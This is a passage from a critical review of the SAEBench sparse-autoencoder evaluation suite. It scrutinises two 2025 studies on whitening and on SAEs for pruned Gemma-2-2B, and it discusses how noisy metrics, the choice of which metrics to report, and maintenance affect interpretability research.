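| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The paper's introduction reports gains of 54 percent on SCR and 372 percent on TPP. Both figures are for ReLU SAEs only, and the second is so large mainly because the starting score was close to zero. Even after whitening, the ReLU SAEs scored lower on both metrics than ordinary TopK SAEs. For TopK SAEs, whitening did not significantly change either metric.

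The ReLU gains may also be partly due to a change in sparsity. A TopK SAE has the same L0 with or without whitening, because its designer sets the number of active latents. A ReLU SAE's L0 depends on the penalty's strength relative to the size of the activations. Sarawatula and Klindt kept the penalties the same while rescaling the activations, and they don't report the resulting L0. SCR and TPP scores both vary with L0, so the comparison can't separate the effects of whitening and sparsity.

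Without SCR and TPP, the paper still has one solid positive result. Whitening raised sparse probing accuracy by about 0.055 for both designs, while lowering explained variance by about 0.04. Single-latent probing depends heavily on the training seed, but chance is unlikely to produce nearly the same average gain in both designs. Whitening therefore seems to make labelled concepts easier to detect from one latent. The paper also claims that whitening improves disentanglement, meaning that different concepts have separate latents. That claim relies on SCR and TPP, the two metrics that Chanin advises against, and for TopK even those don't support it.

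### Compressed models: a baseline that wasn't sparse

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, asked whether an SAE trained on a language model still works on compressed versions of that model. If it does, researchers don't need to train a new SAE for each version.

Gupte and colleagues compressed Gemma-2-2B by pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero. Their method scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 50 scores 5, so it ranks above a weight of 2 on an input of size 1, which scores 2. They removed half of the weights in the model's main components. On the pruned model, they tested the original Gemma Scope SAE, pruned copies of that SAE, and a new SAE trained on the pruned model.

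They used six of SAEBench's tests, leaving out automated interpretability and unlearning. The table shows some of the results for the residual stream at layer 12. The RAVEL row averages scores across the six attributes they tested.

| Measure | Original SAE | Original SAE, 25% pruned | Retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 82 | 89 | 4,659 |
| Explained variance | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.883 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.748 |
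| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.673 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.304 | 0.306 | 0.076 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.028 |

Gupte and colleagues conclude that retraining is unnecessary because the SAE with a quarter of its weights removed matches or beats the retrained one on every metric. But the retrained SAE had 4,659 active latents on an average token, about 57 times as many as the original, and more than 80 percent of its latents fired on over a tenth of all tokens. It was barely sparse, so the comparison doesn't show how well a properly retrained SAE would do. Its low SCR score is unsurprising because ablating 20 latents removes little when thousands are active.

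The original SAE has no clear lead on metrics other than SCR and TPP. The gap on sparse probing is 0.020, while Chanin's repeated runs suggest that a gap between single scores must be at least 0.035 to be reliable. On RAVEL, the retrained SAE did better on all three attributes of cities, and the original did better on all three attributes of Nobel laureates. The claim that the original SAE is better therefore depends largely on SCR and TPP, but choosing other metrics would not fix the baseline.

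The study does support the narrower conclusion that the original SAE still works on the pruned model, where it scored 0.768 on sparse probing and 0.699 on RAVEL. In Chanin's runs on the unpruned model, a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents at the same layer had close scores of 0.756 and 0.696.

The study has other errors that readers can find in its published scores:

- On the output of the feed-forward (MLP) component, the language model's loss before any SAE is inserted is 5.056 in the original SAE's results and 3.125 in the others. It should be the same for all of them if they were tested on the same model and text.
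- Most of the losses are rounded to multiples of 1/64. For the attention and MLP outputs, the whole range between the untouched model and the ablated one is then only three steps (3.125 to 3.172), so loss recovered can only move in thirds. A score of 1.000 against 0.667 is a difference of one rounding step.
- The caption of the absorption chart treats higher scores as better, although the plotted scores measure how much absorption occurs. SAEBench's paper subtracts the score from 1 so that higher is better, which may have caused the confusion.

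### How a shared suite could speed up research

No study compares progress in SAE research with and without the suite, and one would be difficult because every research group gained access to it at the same time. Comparing the years before and after its release would not settle the question either, because version 1.0 came out in March 2025, the same month Google DeepMind's team announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority.

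The evidence that the suite has helped therefore consists of examples. One is the Matryoshka SAE, which ranked fifth of seven designs on the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. A group that tested only reconstruction would have had little reason to pursue it. SAEBench's absorption and RAVEL tests gave other groups a reason to consider it, and the suite's published SAEs let them check the result without training their own.

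New tests can also spread quickly. Kantamneni and colleagues built their 113 probing tasks for a paper critical of SAEs. The package *SAE Probes Benchmark* then made the tasks work with any SAE that SAELens can load, and SAEBench added them to its suite. In May 2026, Chanin found this test the most reliable of those he audited. Improving a test can therefore improve later comparisons by other groups.

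Published results also make mistakes easier to find. SAEBench's standard output includes L0 and the language model's original loss, and because Gupte and colleagues printed these figures, readers can see what went wrong with their baseline. Readers could not have found the problem from SCR and TPP alone. But the software did not prevent the mistake, even though its documentation recommends matched baselines at several sparsities.

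### How it could send research in the wrong direction

Chanin describes progress on SAE designs as a series of small comparisons, in which each group builds on the variant that scored best in the previous one. If the scores are unreliable, groups adopt unhelpful changes and overlook some useful ones.

False progress could build up across papers if researchers keep selecting the best of several noisy scores. When Chanin tested one SAE repeatedly, its sparse probing score with one latent had a standard deviation of 0.009. If a researcher tests ten equally good variants once each, the best score will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, an apparent gain of 0.014. If each following group retests the previous winner as its baseline and tries ten more variants, then after five rounds the papers would have reported a combined gain of about 0.07 without any real improvement.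 Differences between training runs would make the problem worse.

The same noise can hide real improvements. Four changes that each raised the true interpretability score by 0.01 would together be worth having, but each is below the smallest reliable difference of 0.016, so a group that tested each with a single run might well reject all four.

The choice of tests can matter as much as the noise. Chanin cites "The benchmark lottery" (2021), in which Dehghani and colleagues showed that model rankings changed substantially depending on which tasks were used from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. SAEBench avoids a single average that could hide this, but its users make a similar choice when they report only some of the metrics. That choice could easily decide the winner among the four similar Matryoshka variants, because the metrics' rankings of them were almost unrelated.

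Freely available baselines also encourage researchers to use the models that have them. Both 2025 studies ran their main SAEBench tests on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, as did Chanin when he tested SAEs during training. Results can differ between layers of that model. In their release post, Karvonen and colleagues reported that wider dictionaries always did worse on sparse probing in early layers but had mixed results in later ones. The best L0 for this test also varied considerably between layers. A design tuned for layer 12 may therefore work poorly elsewhere, and a group that wants to test this has to produce its own baselines.

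The suite also needs maintenance. An earlier edition of its documentation, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, gave a few installation commands without fixing the versions of other software. The later edition warns of conflicts as other libraries change, lists versions that work together and points to the frozen copy. Karvonen and colleagues credit the MATS research training programme and an Open Philanthropy grant for the original project, but neither their post nor the documentation mentions funding for maintenance. If the maintainers are volunteers, they have little incentive to spend time on repairs that won't lead to a paper.

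### SAEBench since the audit

In early May 2026 the package was at version 0.6.0, which includes sae-probes. It also still includes SCR and TPP, and its documentation doesn't warn users against those two tests. The audit appeared the same month, and the ICML website now lists it too. Researchers who install a newer version should check its default tests and settings before comparing their scores with older ones. Even if a later version drops SCR and TPP from its defaults, readers will still have to check which published conclusions depend on them.
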